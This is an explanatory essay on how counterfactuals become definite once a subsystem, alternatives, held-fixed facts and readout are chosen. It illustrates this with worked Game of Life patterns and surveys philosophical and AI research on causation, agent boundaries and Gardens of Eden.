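# Counterfactuals relative to a subsystem: how an agent inside a world can say what would happen

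## Why a complete description of a world does not say what would have happened

A counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if something were different, such as "If I had left earlier, I would have caught the train." People use counterfactuals to weigh choices, assign blame and explain events, and philosophers have used them to analyse causation, knowledge and free will. Their meaning is hard to define because the situation they describe never occurred. This is clearest in a deterministic world, where the state at any moment fixes everything that comes later. A complete record of that world lists everything that ever happens, and nothing in it corresponds to the words "if I had left earlier". One way to give those words a definite meaning is to choose a part of the world, vary it, and state what stays the same. That part is called the subsystem, and everything outside it is the environment.

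The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970, is a deterministic world simple enough to check by hand. It has no players. It is an endless square grid of cells, each live or dead, and time passes in steps. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live at the next step. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live. Every other cell is dead at the next step. The world's state is a full description of the grid at one step, and its history is the sequence of states.

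```
 block       blinker       glider

. . . .     . . . . .     . . . . .
. # # .     . . . . .     . . # . .
. # # .     . # # # .     . . . # .
. . . .     . . . . .     . # # # .
            . . . . .     . . . . .
```

The block never changes because each of its live cells has three live neighbours and no dead cell beside it has more than two. In the blinker, the two end cells have one live neighbour each and die, while the dead cells directly above and below the middle have three and come alive, so the bar flips between horizontal and vertical. Every four steps, the glider's five-cell shape reappears one cell further down and one cell to the right.

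The rule involves no chance, so each starting grid has only one history. Suppose a grid contains a block, and someone asks what would have happened if the block's lower right cell had been dead at step 10. The record has only one step 10, and the cell is live in it. The question has to be about some other grid, and the record does not determine which one.

### Interventions

Philosophers often write A > C for "if A were the case, C would be the case". The notation does not specify which facts to hold fixed when supposing A, a problem Nelson Goodman identified in 1947. *Counterfactuals* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019) explains it with a match that nobody strikes. "If I had struck the match, it would have lit" seems true, but only given oxygen, a dry match head, little wind and so on. We cannot keep every actual fact except that the match was not struck, because one of those facts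 is that it stayed unlit. Keeping only the facts that would still hold if I had struck it does not help either, since that condition is itself a counterfactual. Most theorists now accept that context helps determine which facts to keep. For example, had Caesar commanded in the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb (if the topic is his brutality) or catapults (if the topic is his choice of weapons).

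The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a more mechanical proposal. Pearl (2009), in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, describes a circuit with two components. A multiplier doubles its input X to give Y, and an adder adds 1 to Y to give Z:

Y = 2X

Z = Y + 1

If an engineer forces Y to 0, the multiplier no longer controls Y, so the engineer replaces the first equation with Y = 0 and leaves the second alone. Then Z = 1, whatever X is. The original pair can also be written as X = Y/2 and Y = Z − 1. The same triples of numbers satisfy both pairs, but the second pair describes a circuit that runs from Z to X. In that circuit, forcing Y to 0 means replacing Y = Z − 1 with Y = 0, which makes X equal to 0 and leaves Z free to take any value. The engineer can't work out which equation to replace from the algebra alone, but can do so from a diagram of the circuit, because it shows which component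 sets which quantity.

This operation is an intervention. It sets a variable to a value directly, so the variable no longer depends on whatever normally determines it. Pearl defines causation in terms of interventions. Y is a cause of Z if, when we replace the equation for Y with a chosen value, the solution for Z depends on which value we choose.

X in the first circuit is an exogenous variable, which means that it can vary freely and the model does not explain its value. Y and Z are endogenous, which means that the model's equations determine their values. A variable can switch between the two types. In Pearl's example, an economist has data from years when governments raised and lowered taxes in response to economic conditions, so the tax rate was endogenous. An official now deciding on a rate has to treat it as exogenous and ask what the economy would do under each rate if other conditions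 were the same.

In notation, let M be the model and u the values of its exogenous variables. Write M_x for the model after someone has replaced the equation for X with X = x. A later lecture by Pearl, the Simons Institute's *The Science of Cause and Effect* (2022), gives the general law as

Y_x(u) = Y_{M_x}(u)

The left side is the value Y would have had if X had been x. The right side is the solution for Y in the altered model. In probabilities, Pearl writes "do" to distinguish acting from observing. P(Rain | Wet) is the chance that it rained given that the grass is wet. P(Rain | do(Wet)) is the chance that it rained given that somebody wetted the grass. This equals P(Rain), because wetting the grass has no effect on earlier weather.

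Bareinboim and colleagues (2021) arrange such questions in a hierarchy of seeing, doing and imagining, which they name after Pearl. A complete history of a Life grid is enough to answer any question about seeing. Bertrand Russell thought an advanced science had no use for the other two kinds of question.

### Russell's case against causes, and Cartwright's reply

In *Mysticism and Logic and Other Essays*, Russell argued that causation is a "relic of a bygone age". His example was gravitational astronomy, which never uses the word "cause". Its differential equations let astronomers calculate, in principle, the arrangement of the bodies at any time from their positions and velocities at one instant. The calculation runs backwards as well as forwards, so later states determine earlier ones in the same sense that earlier states determine later ones. Everyday causal rules, by contrast, have exceptions.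 Putting a penny in the slot of a ticket machine produces a ticket, unless an earthquake upsets the machine first. To rule out such exceptions, one has to include more and more of the surroundings in the "cause", until it is so detailed that it will probably never happen twice.

Some of this does not carry over to Life. A later grid does not fix the earlier one, since an intact block and a block with one corner missing both lead to an intact block (the missing corner has three live neighbours). A cell's future also depends on only part of the world at a time. Its next state depends on nine cells, and its state ten steps later depends on a square of 21 by 21. But Russell's main point still holds, because Conway's rule is a function from grids to grids and does not contain the word "cause".

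According to PhilPapers' *Causal eliminativism*, Russell later softened his position, and his present-day followers mostly hold that causation is real at higher levels but absent from fundamental physics. The most influential reply to Russell came from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979). She agrees with him that laws of association, which describe how often two things occur together, do not yield causal laws, but she denies that we can therefore do without causal laws.

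Her evidence is a letter from TIAA, a company that sold life insurance to college teachers. TIAA wrote that its policyholders lived longer on average than customers of ordinary insurers, but that buying a policy would not make Cartwright live longer. Thirty years later, Cartwright (2009) returned to the letter in *How To Do Things With Causes* and pointed to how long college professors live. The association is real, but buying the policy is useless as a strategy for living longer. In another of her cases, French canal builders in Central America found that spraying oil on swamps controlled malaria and that burying contaminated blankets did not, whatever anybody believed or wanted. She concludes that two worlds could share every law of association and still differ in their causal laws.

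Frequencies can even be misleading about the direction of an effect. Suppose smoking causes heart disease, exercise prevents it more strongly, and smokers exercise much more than nonsmokers. Then smokers may have less heart disease overall, even though smoking raises the risk both among people who exercise and among people who do not. Comparing smokers with nonsmokers gives the right answer only if we hold exercise fixed, and to choose exercise as the factor to hold fixed, we must already know that it affects the heart.

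Cartwright's examples all involve coarse facts, such as owning a policy or smoking. They therefore leave a defender of Russell free to say that a description of every particle would show why policyholders live longer, and that causal laws only make up for missing detail.

### Laws for the whole and models of the parts

In *Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism*, the philosopher Jenann Ismael takes up the harder case, in which the laws are exact and nothing is missing. Such laws connect the state of the whole world at one time with its state at another, so one can use them to work out how history would have gone with a different initial state. But Ismael argues that they have no direct implications about what would happen if a single local quantity in the middle of history varied on its own. The laws tie that quantity to its past, and varying it alone means breaking the tie. She calls such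 suppositions "counterlegals" and thinks they add information that the laws leave out, without conflicting with the laws.

She illustrates this with a car engine. Suppose the engine were a closed universe, with a law that gave its whole state at one time from its whole state at another. Joe, who wants to become a mechanic, could use the law to predict everything the engine will ever do. He would still lack what she calls working knowledge, which requires learning that the camshaft turns rotation into a downward push on the valves, that a spring closes each valve when the push stops, and how the piston's stroke draws in fuel and air. He studies each part with its input varying freely, and only then how the parts restrict one another once assembled. In the assembled engine, a part moves through only some of the range it is capable of, so a law that describes only the assembled engine omits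 what the part would do over the rest of that range. Quite different assemblies could also produce the same overall motion.

Joe learns a causal sub-model of each part. To make one, the modeller chooses which variables are exogenous, over what range they vary, and which facts stay fixed as they vary. Ismael calls these fixed facts invariants. They include the engine's internal layout and conditions that usually go unstated, such as ordinary gravity and a temperature well above absolute zero. A different choice gives a different sub-model. One might let the bolts come loose, or describe the engine as a collection of particles, and the results would complement the first sub-model rather than contradict it.

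An example with three lamps, A, B and C, shows what information is missing. Throughout the history of their world, the lamps are always all on or all off. This could be because C controls both of the others (A = C, B = C), or because C controls A and A controls B (A = C, B = A). Both wirings fit every moment of every history in which nobody interferes. But if somebody set A by hand, B would still match C under the first wiring, whereas it would match A under the second.

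| Situation | C drives both | C drives A, A drives B |
|---|---|---|
| C on, no interference | A on, B on | A on, B on |
| C off, no interference | A off, B off | A off, B off |
| C on, someone sets A off | B on | B off |
| C off, someone sets A on | B off | B on |

A longer record would not help, because every further entry would show all three lamps on or all three off. The same is true of Pearl's multiplier and adder, with numbers in place of on and off. In both cases, one set of solutions is compatible with more than one answer about what an intervention would do.

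### Does the argument hold for Life?

It holds for the lamps but only partly for Life, because of which states each law covers. Three lamps have eight possible joint states, and the law "B repeats A, and A repeats C" allows two of them. Changing A by hand puts the lamps into one of the other six, and we can learn from the law only that those six never occur.

Conway's rule has no such gap. As Maudlin (2004) points out in *Causation, Counterfactuals, and the Third Factor*, it covers every possibility, giving the next state of the centre cell for each of the 512 ways to fill a three-by-three square with live and dead cells. Maudlin imagines a physical world with a rule of this type that somebody picked by flipping a coin 512 times. He argues that even there the rule determines how any complete pattern would have developed if it had differed in some precisely specified way, whether or not the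 altered pattern ever occurs.

Anyone can try this on the basic patterns, keeping every other cell as it was:

- Kill one cell of a block. The remaining three survive with two live neighbours each, the gap has three live neighbours, and after one step the block is whole again.
- Kill any one cell of a blinker. After one step nothing is left.
- Kill the leftmost live cell of the glider drawn above. After one step three live cells remain in an L shape, and after two steps they have become a block, which stays where it is for good.

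An edit at step 10 is no harder to follow than a new starting grid, because the next state depends only on the present one. Ismael's claim about local variation later in history seems too strong for a world like this, at least once the whole edited state is specified. The same is probably true for Newton's equations, given exact positions and velocities for every particle. Her argument is strongest where the law covers only the states that the assembled system actually passes through, as with the lamps or the bolted engine. If the lamps were built out of Life patterns, we still couldn't work out the wiring from the record of on and off, but we could from the grid, by seeing whether the gliders that switch B on come from A or from C.

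The rule does not determine which edit somebody has in mind. "If the glider had not been there" might mean that all five of its cells are dead, or that the glider is somewhere else. "If the corner of the block had been dead" might mean dead for one step, in which case the block repairs itself, or dead from then on. Keeping the corner dead requires overriding the rule at that cell at every step, and the other three cells then remain an L indefinitely. Epidemiologists face the same problem. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* discusses an argument by Hernán and Taubman that the effect of obesity on mortality has no defined value, because the effect of changing someone's weight depends on how one changes it, for example through diet or exercise.

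The background is also open. Conway's rule leads from the actual step 9 to a step 10 in which the corner cell is live. To suppose that cell dead, we can keep the actual past and accept a break in the rule between those two steps, or we can backtrack, which means looking for a different past that leads to the dead cell under the rule. Russell backtracked about human wishes, holding that if our present wishes had been different, the past would have been different. Gallow (2022) observes in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* that, on standard theories, anyone who accepts deterministic laws has to allow that if you had chosen differently, either a law would have failed or the universe would have started differently. Neither is easy to accept. People who agree about the laws still face this choice, and Maudlin remarks in *A Modest Proposal Concerning Laws, Counterfactuals,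 and Explanations* that many counterfactuals seem to have no definite truth value even when nobody disputes the relevant laws.

Settling the counterfactuals also may not settle what caused what. The corner of the block is live at step 11 whether or not it is live at step 10. One side says the corner's state at step 10 is not a cause of its state at step 11, because it makes no difference. The other side can reply that the rule takes whole three-by-three patterns as its input, and the corner is part of the pattern. Maudlin builds a case of this form in his coin-flip world and finds that people who agree on every counterfactual can still disagree about the cause.

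### Four choices

Someone who edits a Life grid acts from outside it. Pearl makes the general point that if a model includes the entire universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing remains outside to do the manipulating. Scientists avoid the problem by studying one piece of the world and summarising the rest as boundary conditions. Their choice of piece affects even the direction of causation. Descartes drew a person looking at an object and moving a hand. When the piece studied is the object, the hand's motion changes the angle of a light ray, but when it is the brain, the light ray makes the hand move.

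Edits to a complete grid are still meaningful, despite Pearl's remark. Two grids that differ in one cell are both valid, and one can run the rule on each and compare the results. But the edit is not an event in either history. This isn't a problem for an observer with the grid on a screen, but it matters to an agent that is itself a pattern on the grid and wants to know what its next move would cause. It also raises the question of whether causal claims depend on who is asking.

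A counterfactual about part of a world becomes definite once somebody has made four choices:

- the subsystem, the part whose alternatives are under consideration;
- the alternatives, the set of states or actions of the subsystem that the counterfactual compares;
- the held-fixed facts, whatever stays the same while the subsystem varies;
- the readout, the feature of the outcome that one compares, and the time at which one looks.

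For Life, let F be the rule, s the actual state of the subsystem, s′ an alternative state, and e the state of the environment at the same step. Let R be the readout, and let Fⁿ mean applying the rule n times. If we hold F and e fixed, the effect after n steps is the difference between R(Fⁿ(s, e)) and R(Fⁿ(s′, e)).

For the glider on an otherwise empty grid, the subsystem could be the three-by-three square that contains it at step 10, with the rule and all the dead cells outside held fixed. The alternatives are the glider as it is, the glider without its leftmost cell, and an empty square. If the readout is the number of live cells at step 12, the answers are five, four and zero. If the readout is whether anything in the original square is live at step 50, the answer is yes only for the damaged glider. It is no for the empty square and also for the intact glider, which by then is ten cells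 away along the diagonal.

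## Choosing the subsystem and drawing its boundary

The simplest subsystem of a Life grid is a fixed set of cells, such as the three-by-three square that contains the glider at step 10. We can choose it without a theory about what the cells contain. But we can't forecast the square from its own contents alone, because cells outside it affect it at every step. We therefore need to know how many of those cells matter.

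Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, give a definition that answers this. Let C be a finite set of cells, B another set of cells, and w any state of the whole grid. Write w|C for the part of w that lies on C, and let F be the rule, as before. B is a boundary for C over k steps if some function G satisfies

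G(w|C, w|B) = Fᵏ(w)|C for every w.

The right side applies the rule to the entire grid for k steps and then keeps only the contents of C. The left side gets the same result from the present contents of C and B. Lewandowski and colleagues call C, together with its boundary and the function G, a boundaried Markov process. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state.) The equation has to hold for every w, so G covers the alternative contents of C that a counterfactual requires, as well as the actual ones.

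In Life, a cell's next state depends on nine cells, itself and its eight neighbours. To predict its state two steps ahead, we need the next states of all nine, which depend on their own neighbours, so we need to know a five-by-five square. Each further step adds one cell on each side of the square.

| Steps ahead | Cells that fix one cell | Cells that fix a three-by-three square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 25 |
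| 2 | 25 | 49 |
| 3 | 49 | 81 |
| 10 | 441 | 529 |
| 40 | 6,561 | 6,889 |
| k | (2k+1)² | (2k+3)² |

These regions are always large enough, though fewer cells may be enough for a particular pattern. They grow because C and its boundary determine the next contents of C but not of the boundary. So the contents of the square at step 50 can depend on 6,889 cells at step 10, only nine of which belong to the subsystem.

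### A machine made of cells

Life patterns can be assembled into a computer that runs any program, so a grid could in principle contain a machine that learns and acts. Lewandowski and colleagues describe such a machine as an embedded automaton with internal, input and output cells. One function determines its next internal state from its input and current internal state, and another determines its output from the same two things. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, the inputs would be observations and the outputs actions. The rule that maps observations to actions is the policy.

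The only condition in their proposition is that, for some number of steps k, the input cells are exactly the boundary of the internal cells. If so, the automaton is equivalent to a boundaried Markov process over k steps, and its environment is a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts on a world and sees only part of it. The automaton's behaviour is then equivalent to a policy with memory acting on that environment. The same stretch of grid can therefore be described correctly either by Conway's rule alone or as an agent that observes and acts.

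The condition rules out influences that bypass the input. If a glider could enter the internal cells through cells that do not count as input, the same input and internal state could lead to different next states, and the machine would have no update function of its own. The number k is there because a machine built from Life patterns may need many world steps to complete one of its own.

This condition is demanding in Life. If a machine's internal cells form a 100 by 100 square and each of its steps takes 60 steps of the world, its boundary is in general a ring 60 cells wide. The machine then has 10,000 internal cells and 38,400 input cells. A protective wall around the machine would not shrink the ring, because the definition covers every state of the grid, including those in which the wall has a hole. An engineer would probably accept a weaker condition that holds only while the wall is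 intact, but then the equivalence would also hold only while the wall is intact.

### Gliders leave their cells

On an otherwise empty grid, the square that contains the glider at step 10 has no live cells from step 18 onwards. A counterfactual about the square therefore soon stops being about the glider. A larger square only delays this, and it also includes anything else in the glider's path.

Living things pose the same problem. Biehl, Ikegami and Polani imagine a model that tracks every particle in the biosphere (*Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*). If we follow the particles that make up a bacterium at one moment, they end up scattered around its surroundings, because the bacterium exchanges them for others. If we follow a fixed region of space instead, the bacterium swims out of it.

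One remedy is to redraw the boundary at each step. Biehl and colleagues credit Krakauer and colleagues with a method that does this by using measures of information to assign each variable at each time to the agent or the environment. But these measures average over all the states the variables could take, so the method gives the same sequence of boundaries for every history. A single sequence cannot follow the bacterium both in a history where it swims left and in one where it swims right.

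A note on the website LocalCharts describes grids that contain two gliders, one of which looks exactly as the other will look seventeen steps later, position included. A fixed formula that reads "the state of the glider" off such a grid would have to return both the present state of one glider and the future state of the other.

### Patterns that extend through time

Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, starts from patterns instead of places. A spatiotemporal pattern is a list of particular cells at particular steps, with a value for each. A moving glider is one such pattern, and its list includes different cells at different steps. Following the computational biologist Randall Beer, Biehl counts the dead cells that touch the live ones as part of the glider, which makes 22 cells at each step, five of them live.

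Anything can be a pattern in this sense, even half a glider together with half a block far away, so a theory has to specify which patterns count as things. Biehl calls the chosen collection an entity set. He requires that a definition of entities not rule out anything that some agents do. Since agents can behave differently in different histories, the entities in one history must be able to differ from those in another. They differ in value if they occupy the same cells at the same steps but have different contents, and in extent if they occupy different cells or steps.

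For a difference in value, Biehl compares two gliders at a single step:

```
 heading down and right     heading up and right

        # . #                      # # #
        . # #                      . . #
        . # .                      . # .
```

Both gliders occupy the same 22 cells once we include the dead ones around them. They differ only in the centre cell and the one above it, whose values are swapped. One step later the gliders occupy different cells, so over any longer period they differ in extent too. A fixed set of cells can vary only in value, so the embedded automaton is a special case of Biehl's scheme.

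Biehl argues that the symmetry of physical laws makes it plausible that living things vary in extent between histories, though we cannot inspect other histories of the real world to check. Given two identical aquariums with a different fish in each, either fish could have been where the other one is.

In *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, Biehl and Polani (2017) use such comparisons to define action in a deterministic world. An entity acts at time t if some other possible history contains an entity that occupies the same cells at t, in exactly the same surroundings, and differs from it at t+1. The two gliders above meet this definition if the entity set includes both. Their surroundings at t are identical, so no one could predict from the surroundings alone which way the glider will go. This is a minimal notion of action. It does not require a goal, and because the world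 is deterministic, the difference at t+1 comes entirely from a difference inside the entity at t.

Biehl also proposes a test for which patterns belong in the entity set: every part should make every other part more probable. Half a soap bubble is rare without the other half, whereas a monkey's leg does little to raise the chance of a tree trunk. Let p(x) be the probability that the whole pattern x occurs, and p(x₁), p(x₂) and so on the probabilities of its parts. The test is that

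p(x) / [p(x₁) × p(x₂) × …] > 1

for every way of dividing x into parts. In a deterministic world, these probabilities come from how likely each starting grid is, and Conway's rule does not supply that.

Biehl and colleagues had earlier tried a simplified version on a four-by-four grid with its edges joined, treating all starting grids as equally likely. They scored patterns only on the division into single cells, using the logarithm of the ratio. In one history with a moving shape, the best pattern with 14 cells at each of three steps scored 54.4. When they shifted the starting grid down by one cell, the same cells scored 39.8, and moving the cells down as well brought the score back to 54.4. Symmetry guarantees the recovery, but the drop shows that the best cells in one history need not be the best in another. They had hoped to recover familiar patterns such as the blinker, but called the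 results inconclusive about structures that matter for agents. The grid was probably too small, since a glider with its dead border does not fit on it.

### When is it still the same glider?

Suppose someone asks what this glider would have done if two of its cells had been swapped at step 10. The altered history contains a glider that moves up instead of down. Biehl treats gliders in two histories as the same glider only if they have the same values and extent. By that standard, the upward glider is a different entity, and no glider could have done anything other than what it did. The standard works for Biehl's purposes because his definition of action compares two entities without requiring them to be the same one.

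A looser standard requires only that the pattern survive the change. Beer's *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014) divides the possible perturbations of a glider into destructive and nondestructive ones. If we extend that division to edits of the glider itself, swapping the two cells is nondestructive, because a glider remains, and killing the glider's leftmost cell at step 10 is destructive, because a block results. But the upward glider left by the swap could just as well be a new glider that replaced the original, so meeting this standard doesn't guarantee that the same glider survived.

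Many questions can be answered without deciding whether the damaged glider is still the same glider. We can use cells to pick out the subsystem at the moment of the edit, then run the rule and read off the result, such as the number of live cells at step 12. Identity matters when the question is about the glider itself, as in "Where would the glider be at step 50?" If the glider has become a block by then, that question has no answer until somebody decides whether the block counts as the glider.

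### Which subsystems are agents?

So far nothing separates an agent from any other subsystem. Even an empty patch of grid meets the condition in Lewandowski and colleagues' proposition if we count the ring around it as its input and its own edge cells as its output. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects to a whole family of models because they describe agent and environment alike, as machines that receive and send signals, so the mathematics doesn't identify which one is the agent. The paper instead looks for a boundary between levels of description inside the system, where it locates the agent's own law of motion, rather than between body and environment. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) accepts the symmetry as a starting point. There the experimenter specifies the boundary, the scale and the time horizon,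 and then looks for asymmetries in how the two sides affect each other.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that exactly fits a pipe reduces the flow as well as any device could, but it isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit does meet the definition, since it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

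Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the squares are icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this goes left. Such a mouse also goes left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

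Kenton and colleagues record these experiments by pairing each ordinary variable with a second variable, its mechanism, which sets how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of the mouse's choice is the mouse's policy. An arrow from the mechanism of the cheese to the policy means that the policy changes when the cheese's odds change and all the other mechanisms are held fixed. A further experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from the means to it. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that position was only a means. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure labels every variable correctly under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and can respond to every change the experimenter makes.

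Whether a subsystem counts as an agent can depend on how much of its history it includes. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before and fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Similarly, a fully trained reinforcement learning policy is in general not an agent by this definition, but the training process that produced it is. A glider also seems to fail, because if there is a block in its path, it flies on unchanged until it is close enough for the block's cells to affect its own.

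*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent in the mouse example only when the diagram includes the mechanism variables, although the causal model is essentially the same without them. The paper offers a graded measure of goal-directedness, defined on ordinary causal diagrams, instead of a yes-or-no answer. Kenton and colleagues also say that the labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the diagram omits what an agent ultimately wants but includes the direct causes of it, the procedure labels those causes as the goal.

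### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalise this dependence in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from a common account of agency, in which an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that whoever judges whether something is an agent must make a prior commitment for each of these requirements, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

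- The boundary. A person holding a stick can count as a person with a tool or as one longer system. A learning program's boundary can enclose its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and quantities such as its optimal policy can change with the choice.
- The source of action. Whether a part originates its own action depends on the causal variables in the model, and here they rely on Kenton and colleagues.
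- The goal. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20° has, on one reading, the goal of setting the room to 20°. To dismiss such goals as meaningless, one needs a principle that says which goals count.
- Adaptation. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if adapting means changing the rule.

The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal definition and a proof to later work. Their examples make a good case that a judgement about agency needs all four commitments, but give less support to the claim that the choices are arbitrary. Some boundaries are far more useful for prediction than others. For example, a boundary drawn around a bacterium lets us predict much more than one drawn around half of it and some nearby water. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible principle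 for choosing a frame, but leave open which principles are defensible.

### Is the procedure circular?

A counterfactual about part of a world has no definite meaning until we choose a subsystem, yet *Discovering Agents* uses counterfactuals to find the subsystem. This seems circular, because we would have to know what the mouse would do under other conditions to learn that it is an agent, and we would have to know that it is an agent before asking what it would do.

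This circle is mostly harmless, because the two sets of counterfactuals have different subsystems. The experiments vary the ice, the cheese and the choice one at a time, and Kenton and colleagues assume from the outset that somebody has specified how to measure and set each of them. None of that requires anyone to know which variables belong to an agent. In Life the starting point is firmer still. The cells come with the world, and the rule says what follows from any edit, so we could test any patch for agency without knowing in advance which patches are agents. (Whether counterfactual talk in general is circular is a separate question.)

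Because of this dependence, the test cannot find agents in a bare record of the world unless someone chooses the variables first. Kenton and colleagues advise that variables should be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. Variables for single cells meet this condition, but "there is a glider here" and "there is a glider one cell to the right" do not, because the two gliders would need some cells to be both live and dead. The modeller avoids this conflict by using a single variable for position, as in the mouse example. But to define "the mouse's position", the modeller must already have decided which matter is the mouse, at every moment and in every alternative history. We can then use the test to find out whether the mouse is an agent, but not to find the boundary between the mouse and the ice.

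## Choosing the alternative state, and what past it is given

In the basic procedure for a Life grid, we stop the grid at some step t, replace the subsystem's state s with an alternative s′, leave the surroundings e unchanged, and run Conway's rule forward. We then compare the result with the unedited run.

We have already seen that a block with one cell killed is whole again a step later, and that a blinker with one cell killed disappears. Counting each cell's live neighbours shows why. Here is the block without its lower right cell:

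```
 edited block     live neighbours     one step later

 . . . .          1 2 2 1             . . . .
 . # # .          2 2 2 1             . # # .
 . # . .          2 2 3 1             . # # .
 . . . .          1 1 1 0             . . . .
```

The killed cell is the only dead one with three live neighbours, so nothing else comes alive.

In the blinker, we can kill either an end cell or the middle one:

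```
 end cell killed    live neighbours       middle cell killed   live neighbours

 . . . . .          1 2 2 1 0             . . . . .            1 1 2 1 1
 . # # . .          1 1 1 1 0             . # . # .            1 0 2 0 1
 . . . . .          1 2 2 1 0             . . . . .            1 1 2 1 1
```

In both cases no live cell has the two live neighbours it needs to survive, and no dead cell has the three it needs to come alive, so the grid is empty one step later. The same happens to any two live cells on an otherwise empty grid.

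Different grids can merge like this because Conway's rule does not preserve all the information in a grid. Of the 512 ways to fill a three-by-three square, 140 make the centre cell live at the next step and 372 make it dead, so a dead cell has many possible pasts. Once two histories reach the same grid they stay identical, since the next grid depends only on the present one. Killing the corner of the block at step 10 therefore leaves the grid, and so every readout, unchanged from step 11 onwards. Killing one cell of the blinker does make a lasting difference, but the result is the same whichever of the three cells we kill.

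### Erasing a glider

In a 2012 online discussion about how to define a counterfactual in Life, one participant proposed going back to an earlier state of the grid, erasing a glider and resuming the run. Another objected that erasing a glider is against the rules of the game. To make the edited grid part of a legal history, one would have to trace it backwards to find a past that leads to it.

The objection applies to every edit, however small, because the actual step 9 leads to only one step 10.

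Tracing backwards usually gives too many answers. Suppose the grid contains only a single glider, and we erase it at step 10. The edited grid is empty. It could have been empty all along, or it could have held one live cell at step 9, or a thousand live cells too far apart to help one another survive. The objector made this point too, and suggested asking instead whether the glider would have made any difference later on, or would have hit something and disappeared without a trace. We can answer that without a past by running the grid with and without the glider and seeing whether the two runs merge.

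Other questions do require the alternative state to have a past. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, gives the example of John, who ate breakfast this morning. We might say that if he had forgotten to, he would have missed breakfast for the first time in months. Dorr attributes to Maudlin a recipe that edits the present and only runs forward. This recipe cannot confirm the claim about John, because it gives the edited world no past. Similarly, if a stream of gliders crosses the grid in Life and we erase one, "this would have been the first gap in the stream" is true only if the edited grid has a past that contains the earlier gliders.

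### Grids that have no past

For some edited grids, the backward search finds no predecessor. A pattern with no predecessor is called a Garden of Eden, and it can occur only at step 0. According to LifeWiki's *Garden of Eden*, mathematicians knew from the start that Life has such patterns, because of a theorem by Edward Moore and John Myhill. *Cultivating the Garden of Eden* (Beer, 2022) states the theorem, which says that a rule of this type has Gardens of Eden if and only if it has "twins", two different finite patterns that lead to the same result.

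Beer's twins for Life are a five-by-five square of dead cells and the same square with one live cell at its centre. We can swap one for the other anywhere in a grid without affecting the next step, because the lone cell dies and gives its neighbours only one live neighbour each. A count then shows that some patterns have no predecessor. Divide a large square into n² squares of side five. Each small square has 2²⁵ fillings, but two of them are interchangeable, so the large square can lead to at most (2²⁵ − 1)^(n²) different results. Those results are patterns on a square one cell smaller on every side, and there are 2^((5n − 2)²) such patterns. Once n exceeds about 465 million,

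(2²⁵ − 1)^(n²) < 2^((5n − 2)²)

so there are more patterns than ways to produce them.

The known Gardens of Eden are far smaller than this proof requires. Roger Banks found the first in 1971, a 33 by 9 pattern with 226 live cells, and people have since found many that fit in a 10 by 10 square. Beer showed that none fits in a 7 by 7 square, using a computation that took several years and covered about 563 trillion patterns.

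So every alternative state of a three-by-three square has some predecessor if its surroundings can be anything. If the surroundings are held fixed, changing one cell can rule out every past. Salo and Törmä (2022), in *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?*, study a repeating pattern they call köynnös, Finnish for "vine". Each of its live cells has three live neighbours and each dead cell has four, so it never changes. If we flip any one of its cells, the 61 by 55 patch around that cell is a Garden of Eden. We can still run the edited grid forward. The change spreads left and right by one column per step and never disappears, whereas a block that loses one cell is restored on the next step.

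Finding one predecessor isn't always enough either. Salo and Törmä proved that for every n, some pattern has a past of exactly n steps. Their example is a large enough patch cut from the damaged köynnös after it has run forward for n steps. An edited grid could therefore have a lawful past of only five steps when the question requires ten.

The same paper answers a question Conway posed in 1972, with a $50 prize, about whether a stable pattern could have only itself as a predecessor, apart from debris some distance away. *A Conway 'Game of Life' Conjecture Settled After 29 years* (2022) recounts that he called such a pattern "Godlike" in 1992. Salo and Törmä found a still life, a finite pattern that never changes, that contains a patch of this kind. The patch is a 22 by 28 rectangle with eight cells missing at each corner. If it is present at any step, it was in the same place one step earlier,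 and so at every step back to step 0. A glider can destroy it, but nothing can build or restore it. According to LifeWiki's *Unique father problem*, an enthusiast had reduced the number of live cells in such a still life to 154 by April 2025.

### Should unreachable alternatives count?

Whether to include unreachable states depends on what we want to learn. If we want to know how a state would develop, we have no reason to leave them out. Conway's rule gives every grid a next step, and any grid can be a starting grid. Similarly, Ismael's mechanic learns what a camshaft does by moving it through positions it never reaches in the assembled engine.

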